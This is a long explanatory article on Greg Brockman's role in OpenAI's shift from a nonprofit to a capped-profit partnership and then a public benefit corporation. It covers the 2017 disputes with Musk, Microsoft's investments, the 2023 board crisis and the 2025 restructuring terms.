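# Greg Brockman and OpenAI's move from nonprofit to capped-profit and public benefit corporation

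## The nonprofit and the 2017–2018 dispute over money and control

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe in May 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. OpenAI began as a charity, put most of its work into a "capped-profit" company in 2019, and turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Brockman helped negotiate the first for-profit plans in 2017, co-wrote the 2019 announcement, and defended the changes under oath in 2026, after Musk sued.

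The founders wanted someone other than Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In their certificate of incorporation, they promised that the technology would "benefit the public" and that the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as quoted in a court motion by OpenAI (2025). The phrase "when applicable" gave them a good deal of discretion, and an amended certificate of April 2020 replaced open-sourcing the technology with distributing it. The founders also renounced "the private gain of any person", which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated as undisputed in her January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

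A nonprofit has no owners. It can accept donations, borrow and charge for services, but it cannot sell shares, because nobody may take its profits. It can, however, own a company that sells shares. In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued over whether to create a company that could take investors' money and who would run it.

When OpenAI launched, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless", suggested the $1 billion figure, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. Donors actually gave about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020. Musk posted in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but he later testified that he had given $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*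 (2026). The $38 million included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent.

### The case for more money

OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about money while training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Sutskever explained to Musk in an email of 12 June 2017 why they needed more computing power. Large computer clusters had once been useful only for running many experiments side by side, so a university lab could keep up with Google. Now engineers could combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) to run a single experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time, and Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it involved only the simple one-against-one game and very small neural networks. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs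 within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to ensure computing power was not a constraint.

In a longer email on 12 July, Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He reasoned that researchers lost track of experiments that ran longer and used a bigger model when experiments ran shorter, so hardware speed limited what anyone could discover. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, along with a staff that would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, but Sutskever saw "reason to believe" that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI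 for-profit*, a selection it made while fighting Musk's lawsuit.

The sums for the coming year were small. Sutskever put the 5,000 GPUs at no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run, which is less than Musk alone was then giving at an annual rate. The case for bringing in investors rested on spending in later years, about which Sutskever was guessing. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. The $10 billion ceiling now looks far too low, since Microsoft alone agreed to invest that much in January 2023. But he was right that spending would grow, which is what mattered for the choice of structure.

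Later accounts make the 2017 estimate sound larger than it was. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, which Brockman co-signed days after Musk first sued, the founders understood in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". Sutskever's July 2017 email gave a total rather than an annual figure. Musk called for "billions per year immediately" in a December 2018 email, after he had left.

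On 13 July 2017, Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and then OpenAI's legal form. Brockman reported afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Musk forwarded a news article on China's plans for AI and suggested that this might be another reason to "change course". Brockman replied on 21 July with a path in three stages: a research nonprofit through the end of 2017, a for-profit doing "AI research + hardware" from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Musk replied that he had his own game plan to discuss. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

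These messages from the time support OpenAI's claim that Musk favoured some kind of for-profit in the summer of 2017. He had doubted the nonprofit even before it existed, writing to Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

### Equity, control and the post of chief executive

The founders agreed that they needed a company long before they agreed on who should own it. On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his go-between with OpenAI, wrote up Brockman's and Sutskever's position. Her notes appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on the court exhibits, but OpenAI left them out of its own selection. The pair's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk in charge for the first two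 or three years if power then passed to a wider group, and they wanted his share of control to relate to the hours he put in. On ownership, Brockman was still "instinctually anchored on equal split", a position Zilis told Musk she disagreed with. Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much.

Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and asked Zilis to encourage the two to start their own company.

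Brockman told the jury on 5 May 2026 that at a face-to-face confrontation in 2017, after the others had refused to give Musk absolute control, Musk physically threatened him and then stormed out. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to an AFP report published in The Nightly as *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Brockman was a defendant recalling a quarrel from almost nine years earlier, but the emails show that Musk had lost patience by the end of August 2017.

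By 4 September Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares and sounded "fairly non-negotiable", according to a text exchange between Zilis and Brockman. OpenAI attributes the remark to Zilis and the compilation of the texts to Brockman. That autumn Brockman and Sutskever proposed a split that would have given Musk a bare majority and the two of them 11% each, Brockman testified on 4 May 2026, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. The proposal was never carried out.

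In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by him and three more seats for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary of the email omits the second clause, though the full text appears below it. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But each new director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and preserved his majority, for as long as he liked.

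Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on 15 September. According to notes of a call that month, he asked how to get from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", and added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and by "B-corp" the founders meant a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) pointed out that Musk's lawyers later quoted the "essentially philanthropic" part to the court but left out the part about a B-corp or C-corp. OpenAI says Musk also wanted to be chief executive, which an email from the time confirms. It also says he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, though the only evidence for this is OpenAI's own account.

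Sutskever sent that email, headed "Honest Thoughts" and signed "Greg & Ilya", to Musk and Altman on 20 September. In it, he and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that although he had said he did not want such control, the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him, since he insisted on the title of chief executive while saying he hated the job. OpenAI's purpose, they wrote, was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also questioned Altman, saying his reasons for wanting the same title had kept changing. They admitted that they had not pushed harder on control because they had let the prospect of a payout two or three years off "drive our decisions".

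Nine minutes later Musk replied that this was "the final straw". He told them they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

Musk testified at trial that the others had gone back on an agreement and really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. He said his own majority would have shrunk quickly as investors came in. His account of their motives is hard to reconcile with the email of 20 September, in which Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would compromise on control. But Brockman also admitted in the email that the prospect of money had shaped how he negotiated, which supports Musk on a narrower point.

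Altman wrote to Musk the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. Musk's lawyers later contrasted this assurance with Brockman's private notes. OpenAI also left this message out of its December 2024 selection. OpenAI says LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

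By OpenAI's account, Musk explained in October what commitment would mean: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a set period, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they did leave. Brockman and Sutskever considered these terms but never accepted them. A few weeks later, Musk began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says the merger came with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, with more to follow. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever had already given one reason against using Tesla, which was that it owed its shareholders the highest return it could get. OpenAI adds that its staff did not want to work there.

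### Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017

Brockman kept private notes throughout, which Musk calls a diary and which Musk's lawyers obtained during the lawsuit. In the passages OpenAI has published, the entry for 6 November 2017 begins with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman discussing what to do about Musk and Tesla. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman cared most that the other two be motivated, and said that if the nonprofit would not make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". Brockman and Sutskever then had breakfast together, after which Brockman wrote: "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", though how to get there was "not super clear".

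Brockman then considered what they could tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He drafted a weaker statement instead, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He wrote that they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not currently make them move faster. He was "not feeling so great about all of this", and wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", since they still hoped for a for-profit without Musk.

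OpenAI marks an omission at this point. The text then turns to a meeting with Musk, who was gloomy about donations. He said that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash, that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that donors would "run to the hills" at a figure like $10 billion. But he told them to go ahead and try. Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better. He also concluded that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

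Musk's lawyers read the entry as a confession. They argued that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", assured him that they were committed to the nonprofit so that he would keep supporting it, and knew at the time that converting it would be wrong.

OpenAI replied in a post on 16 January 2026 that Brockman and Sutskever had been weighing Musk's demand that they commit. It said they thought it would be deceptive to accept his terms and later form a for-profit without his approval, so they did not accept. The post quotes more of the same entry, including a ranking that puts a b-corp "w/ appropriate control structure" first, a nonprofit with plenty of funding second, and quitting third. According to another line, Sutskever felt that they morally should not push Musk out. OpenAI says the wish for a b-corp was "not a secret" from Musk and his staff.

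The text around the word "lie" favours OpenAI. Brockman was declining to make a promise because he might break it. The cautious statement he drafted next, which the quotation in Musk's filing omits, shows him looking for something true to say.

The claim that there was no secret is much harder to accept. If Brockman had told Musk that he still wanted a for-profit without Musk, he would have had no reason to expect Musk to complain, "correctly", that he had been dishonest about it. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever had asked Zilis whether a b-corp *with* Musk was still possible, which is a different plan. Musk heard the September assurance and then, according to Brockman's record of the November meeting, that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". That was true but incomplete. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "maybe we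 should flip to a for profit" and that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Those lines are in the ruling on FindLaw but not in OpenAI's reply. Gonzalez Rogers held that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", and left the question for a jury. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so this was not a finding of intent.

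Brockman's "morally bankrupt" line was about taking the nonprofit away from Musk, who still sat on its board and had paid for much of it. Musk's lawyers read the line too broadly, since Brockman did not call a for-profit wrong in itself. OpenAI's commentary adds a condition that Brockman did not, limiting the line to the case in which they had first accepted Musk's terms.

### The coin offering and Musk's departure

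Over the winter the founders looked for a way to raise billions without money from Musk or Tesla. One idea was to sell digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that they should try to raise $10 billion this way, through a for-profit subsidiary. On 21 January Altman warned him that members of the safety team had many concerns. Ten days later Musk rejected the plan, saying it would cause a "massive loss of credibility", and said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

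Brockman answered that evening. He wrote that he and Sutskever had come to the same view of the coin offering, and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public sale. Their conversations with wealthy people had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and said that to keep it they had to try their "best to remain a non-profit", since their duty was to humanity. The email was still considerably more favorable to the nonprofit than what Brockman had written for himself in November.

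On 1 February Musk forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI, who proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and fund AI research from sales of self-driving cars. Musk called this "exactly right". The others refused again, and on 20 February he resigned from the board and said goodbye to the staff. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to raise the billions they thought they could, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He agreed to go on donating and advising, and paid just under $10 million more towards the rent, the last of it in September 2020.

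Zilis kept him informed, writing on 25 March 2018 that the coin offering had been abandoned and that Altman was thinking through an investment by four or five large companies, with their return capped at 50 times what they put in.

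## The 2019 capped-profit company and Microsoft's investments

A year later, OpenAI's leaders set up a company that capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, twice the figure Zilis had relayed. OpenAI (2019) announced the company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March in a post signed by Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the new company, which employed around 100 people. The original charity kept its educational programmes, some policy work and the power to govern the new company.

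Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had decided to grow "much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. They wanted to raise that money without giving up the mission, but knew of no existing legal structure that "strikes the right balance". TechCrunch reported that Sutskever wrote on Reddit the same day that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge of research, let alone build AGI, without massively increasing its spending on compute.

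The post does not explain why a public benefit corporation (PBC) would not have sufficed, although Brockman and Sutskever had wanted one in November 2017 and Musk had registered one. Brockman came closest to explaining this in an April 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman*. He said that a for-profit company owes so much to its shareholders that "there are certain decisions that you just cannot make". Directors of a PBC have more freedom, but they still cannot ignore shareholders' returns. In a limited partnership, the partners' contract sets most of the duties, so OpenAI could put its mission first outright. If that was OpenAI's reasoning, it was a good argument for the 2019 structure, and it counts against the PBC structure OpenAI adopted in 2025.

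### The safeguards

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold stakes but do not run it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP. The partnership's first legal duty was to the Charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

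Brockman chaired the eight-member board, and Altman and Sutskever were the other two employees on it. The post does not identify which directors held stakes, so outsiders could not check the rule that only a minority could hold them. The rule was harder to apply to Reid Hoffman, a non-employee director whose charitable foundation was one of the first investors. OpenAI's page now lists Zilis as a director on the day of the announcement, but TechCrunch's report from that day lists Sue Yoon instead.

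Brockman and Sutskever left room to change the safeguards, writing that they might "update our implementation as the world changes" while remaining committed to the mission "legally and personally".

### How the return cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns in advance with each limited partner. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a fund that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If its stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If the stake earned $900 million, the fund would keep all of it.

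The cap limited investors' returns but did not guarantee any. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI also reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI. In April 2023, Sutskever still described the arrangement as temporary, saying in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them.

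In the 2019 post, Brockman and Sutskever expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. It seems to have fallen quickly. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a LessWrong post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", and takes him to mean the cap on new investments. With a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million. The lower caps probably mattered more to the nonprofit than the 100-times cap, because investors put in far more money later.

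The Economist reported in November 2023, without giving a source, that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025 "thanks to a rule change". According to the LessWrong post, the technology news site The Information had also reported this in 2023, and OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The claim therefore rests on two press reports, or on one if The Economist relied on The Information.

A rise of 20% a year would greatly change how returns are divided between investors and the nonprofit. If the increases compound, the first investors' cap would be 120 times their investment in 2025 and would pass 1,000 times in 2037. In the example above, the fund's limit would exceed $3 billion in 2031, leaving nothing for the nonprofit. A fixed cap gives the nonprofit every dollar beyond the limit, however long it takes to arrive, but a cap rising 20% a year outpaces any investment that grows more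 slowly.

### The objections of 2019 and Brockman's replies

TechCrunch compared the announcement with the founders' 2015 statement that they wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It reported that some people thought the new company was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have allowed huge returns without making profits look unlimited in practice.

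Brockman did not dispute that the cap would limit returns only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. He told Fridman that success was the case "we're optimizing for". If OpenAI built AGI, the value would be "astronomical", and the capped returns would be a small fraction of it. Investors and employees would get about as much as they would from "a pretty successful startup". The nonprofit would hold legal title to the rest, though anyone who thought AGI was a fantasy would expect nothing to be left over.

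The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan thought that this was the real disagreement. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote the day after the announcement and published with some edits in 2020, he said that the critics understood OpenAI's argument but did not think OpenAI believed it. They took talk of AGI as a front for staying solvent. Irpan himself put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10%, and thought the restructuring made sense for people who expected it sooner.

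Later events weakened the objection that the cap hardly mattered. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in early 2025. If the company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first backers' stakes had grown to at least 100 times their original value, before dilution in later rounds. By then, investors were also reportedly pushing OpenAI to remove the caps. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* took this as a sign that the caps were more than a technical nuisance. That seems right, since investors have little reason to fight a limit they never expect to reach.

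Irpan's other questions have held up much better. He asked what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards an ordinary for-profit, how anyone could know that the cap on investors' returns would not rise from 100 times to 1,000 times their investment, and whether directors with stakes might use their wealth to take over the board.

Fridman similarly asked Brockman why OpenAI would not keep the power of an AGI to itself. Brockman answered, "The charter." When Fridman asked how the Charter affected daily work, Brockman said that ultimate power lay with the nonprofit's board, which had a duty to the mission, but that employees were in some ways "the most empowered ones" because they held "the keys to the technical kingdom". He said OpenAI therefore needed people who believed in the Charter enough to act against their own interests, and would "have to work to preserve" that culture as it grew.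 Employees had objected many times while the leadership designed the Charter, he said, and anyone could still pull him, Altman or Sutskever aside.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI took the culture seriously. The journalist Karen Hao, who reported from inside the company for MIT Technology Review, found that it tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter and that Brockman recited the text "like scripture" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). She also found a company preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. Neither finding resolves Irpan's concern. The directors chose their own successors, and managers chose the staff and judged their devotion to the Charter, so every check that Brockman described depended on people inside OpenAI.

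Brockman argued that the choice between nonprofit and for-profit mattered less than who benefited. He thought that "not enough happens in nonprofits" and too much happens in for-profit companies, and he cited rainforest logging as an example of what companies do when society sets the wrong guardrails. He compared a for-profit company to an AGI because both are more powerful than any person, somewhat autonomous, and able to do enormous good if people constrain them properly. He called OpenAI LP "a road in between". By this standard, the constraints were the most important part of the 2019 structure, and weakening them later would need a better justification than raising more money.

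### Microsoft's money

OpenAI (2019) announced on 22 July, in a post signed by Brockman alone, that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to develop supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Brockman wrote that the obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

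Two days later, Brockman answered emailed questions from the journalist Jeremy Kahn. He said that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake in the company and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet taken. He saw no conflict with OpenAI's founding ideals, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on returns for Microsoft, its largest investor, saying only that Microsoft was not part of the first round (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Kahn noted that some of the $1 billion might go back to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

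Microsoft has invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. That includes the first $1 billion and the $10 billion of January 2023, which leaves about $2 billion invested in between.

OpenAI and Microsoft have never published the full terms of these deals, and most of what is known about them comes from the press. Microsoft had a right to a large share of OpenAI's future profits and could veto any change to that right, according to Holmes, Drew and Koehn in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits*. Newer investors hoped Microsoft would give up some of that share because the arrangement reduced the value of their own. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a secondary account by a firm that researches private companies, puts the earliest investors and employees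 first in line for profits. Microsoft comes next, collecting until it has recovered its $13 billion and then continuing up to its own cap.

Microsoft also received a share of revenue, which OpenAI owed whether or not it made a profit. OpenAI was losing money, so this was the more immediate cost. The share going to commercial partners, chiefly Microsoft, was 20% in September 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to share 8% revenue with Microsoft, partners* (2025), citing a report by The Information.

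The licences covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. On paper, the directors could cut off the largest investor's access to new technology by declaring that AGI had arrived. This gave the board strong leverage over Microsoft, but Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI because it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on.

### "Not commercial products"

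In the March 2019 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could be most useful at that stage by working only on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". They hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

About 15 months later, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model, through an API, an interface that let customers connect their own software to the model. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that September. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (December 2020), Brockman described GPT-3 and the API as OpenAI's first general-purpose system of immediate commercial use. Tech Brew was by then calling OpenAI a "research and deployment company". ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made OpenAI a consumer business.

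The sentence about products began with the word "today", so it was not a promise about the future. The hope of leaving the question of returns until after AGI did concern the future, and OpenAI gave it up within a year and a half. Brockman had also said that OpenAI was avoiding products because they would change its focus, and he may well have meant it. But once OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from investors and had something people would pay for, it had a strong incentive to sell. The 2019 safeguards let the board overrule investors, but did not require it to stop OpenAI from selling products.

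### The board uses its power

At a conference in Paris on 10 November 2023, Microsoft president Brad Smith praised OpenAI's nonprofit control and contrasted it with Meta, which he described as entirely controlled by one person. A week later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. According to The Economist, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision only a few minutes before Altman did.

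By then only six directors remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and three who did not work for OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman after discussing in private for weeks whether he and Brockman were fit to run the company. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman but said that he would stay at the company, as Fortune (2023) reported. Brockman resigned the same day.

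Legally, the structure worked as OpenAI had described it in 2019. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague, and no investor had a vote. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) explained that OpenAI had designed the arrangement to limit any one company's control over its technology. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion but could not stop the dismissal.

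Microsoft could, however, offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Nadella invited Altman to lead a new AI laboratory there, and by 20 November the vast majority of OpenAI's 700 or so employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the remaining directors resigned. The employees had all agreed in writing that the Charter came before their financial stakes, but no agreement could oblige them to keep working for OpenAI. Many also had money at risk, since the company was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares. After Altman's return, OpenAI gave employees an extra month to join the sale, according to a report in a list of coverage kept by the writer Gwern. Brockman had told Fridman in 2019 that the employees held the keys, and he had counted on them to use their power for the Charter, but most of them now used it against the board that was supposed to enforce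 the Charter.

The directors gave way within days. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first. Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Isn’t Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat* that the new board did not plan to give seats to Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft soon received only a nonvoting observer's seat, so the nonprofit kept formal control of the company. Obsolete doubted that the nonprofit's board would ever again meaningfully stand up to the chief executive.

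That doubt is reasonable, but the directors had also made their own position much weaker than necessary. They warned almost nobody and never fully explained the dismissal to the staff, so it is hard to know whether employees would have accepted one that the board had prepared for and justified.

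## The 2025 public benefit corporation and the objections to it

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the plan (OpenAI, 2024), the capped-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value supported by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

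OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation mainly to raise money. In 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and investors on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Brockman and Sutskever had presented much the same feature as a safeguard in 2019, and every investor had agreed to it.

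Brockman's part in the plan is hard to trace. News of the conversion came out while he was on leave, from August to November 2024. He was back as president by December, but OpenAI published the announcement under the company's name alone. Altman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, signed the statements that followed in 2025. Brockman had lost his board seat in November 2023, so he had no vote when the directors approved the final terms.

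### Objections to the December plan

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan within a day. He pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights, and worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

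Twelve former employees made a related argument in April 2025, in a brief submitted in Musk's lawsuit. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was critical to the mission. According to the brief, leaders also told candidates that the structure set OpenAI apart from Google and Anthropic and was a reason to join, and they made the same case to staff who were thinking of leaving for a competitor. If that is right, OpenAI used the nonprofit's control to attract people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was staying, that the mission would not change, and that Anthropic, where some of the twelve then worked, was also a PBC. This did not address their complaint that the nonprofit would lose control.

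The same month, former employees joined the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that OpenAI had designed its structure to use market forces without letting them overwhelm its charitable purpose, and that giving up control over AGI would violate that purpose.

The letter went to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Under the December plan, both attorneys general would have kept their authority over the nonprofit but lost most of their authority over the business. Only shareholders could then have sued the company for neglecting its mission.

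A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations went further and accused OpenAI of having already broken the law. In a petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which the San Francisco Foundation published, they argued that all of a charity's assets are held in charitable trust and that OpenAI had been failing for years to protect its own. OpenAI had already conceded on control when it replied, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

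### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC after all, and would also own a large part of it. Taylor wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the attorneys general more of the credit, writing in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI changed course "after engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Bonta.

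OpenAI did not restore the caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but made less sense now that there were many strong AGI companies. Competition does make it less likely that one company will capture most of the gains from AGI, which makes the caps less necessary but doesn't show that they did any harm. His stronger argument was that ordinary stock would be simpler. Under the old structure, an investor had to work out the limit on each stake and who would be paid first.

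### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission. Jennings had reviewed the transaction for a year with the help of the investment bank Moelis. She and Bonta agreed not to object, subject to conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares.

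Other shareholders also have some power over the board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If every share had voted at the time of the restructuring and the Foundation had opposed a removal, the other holders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined votes, which they could not have reached without Microsoft.

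The Foundation keeps its powers only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must tell California 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a material cut in those powers. This notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but the memorandum does not let him veto the decision.

The company's directors may balance profit against the mission on most questions, as in any PBC, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But the memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so the line between safety decisions and commercial ones is unclear. Not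 For Private Gain objected that the mission-only rule did not clearly extend to lobbying, where shareholders' interests might also conflict with the mission.

The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. In *Our structure*, OpenAI explained the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards.

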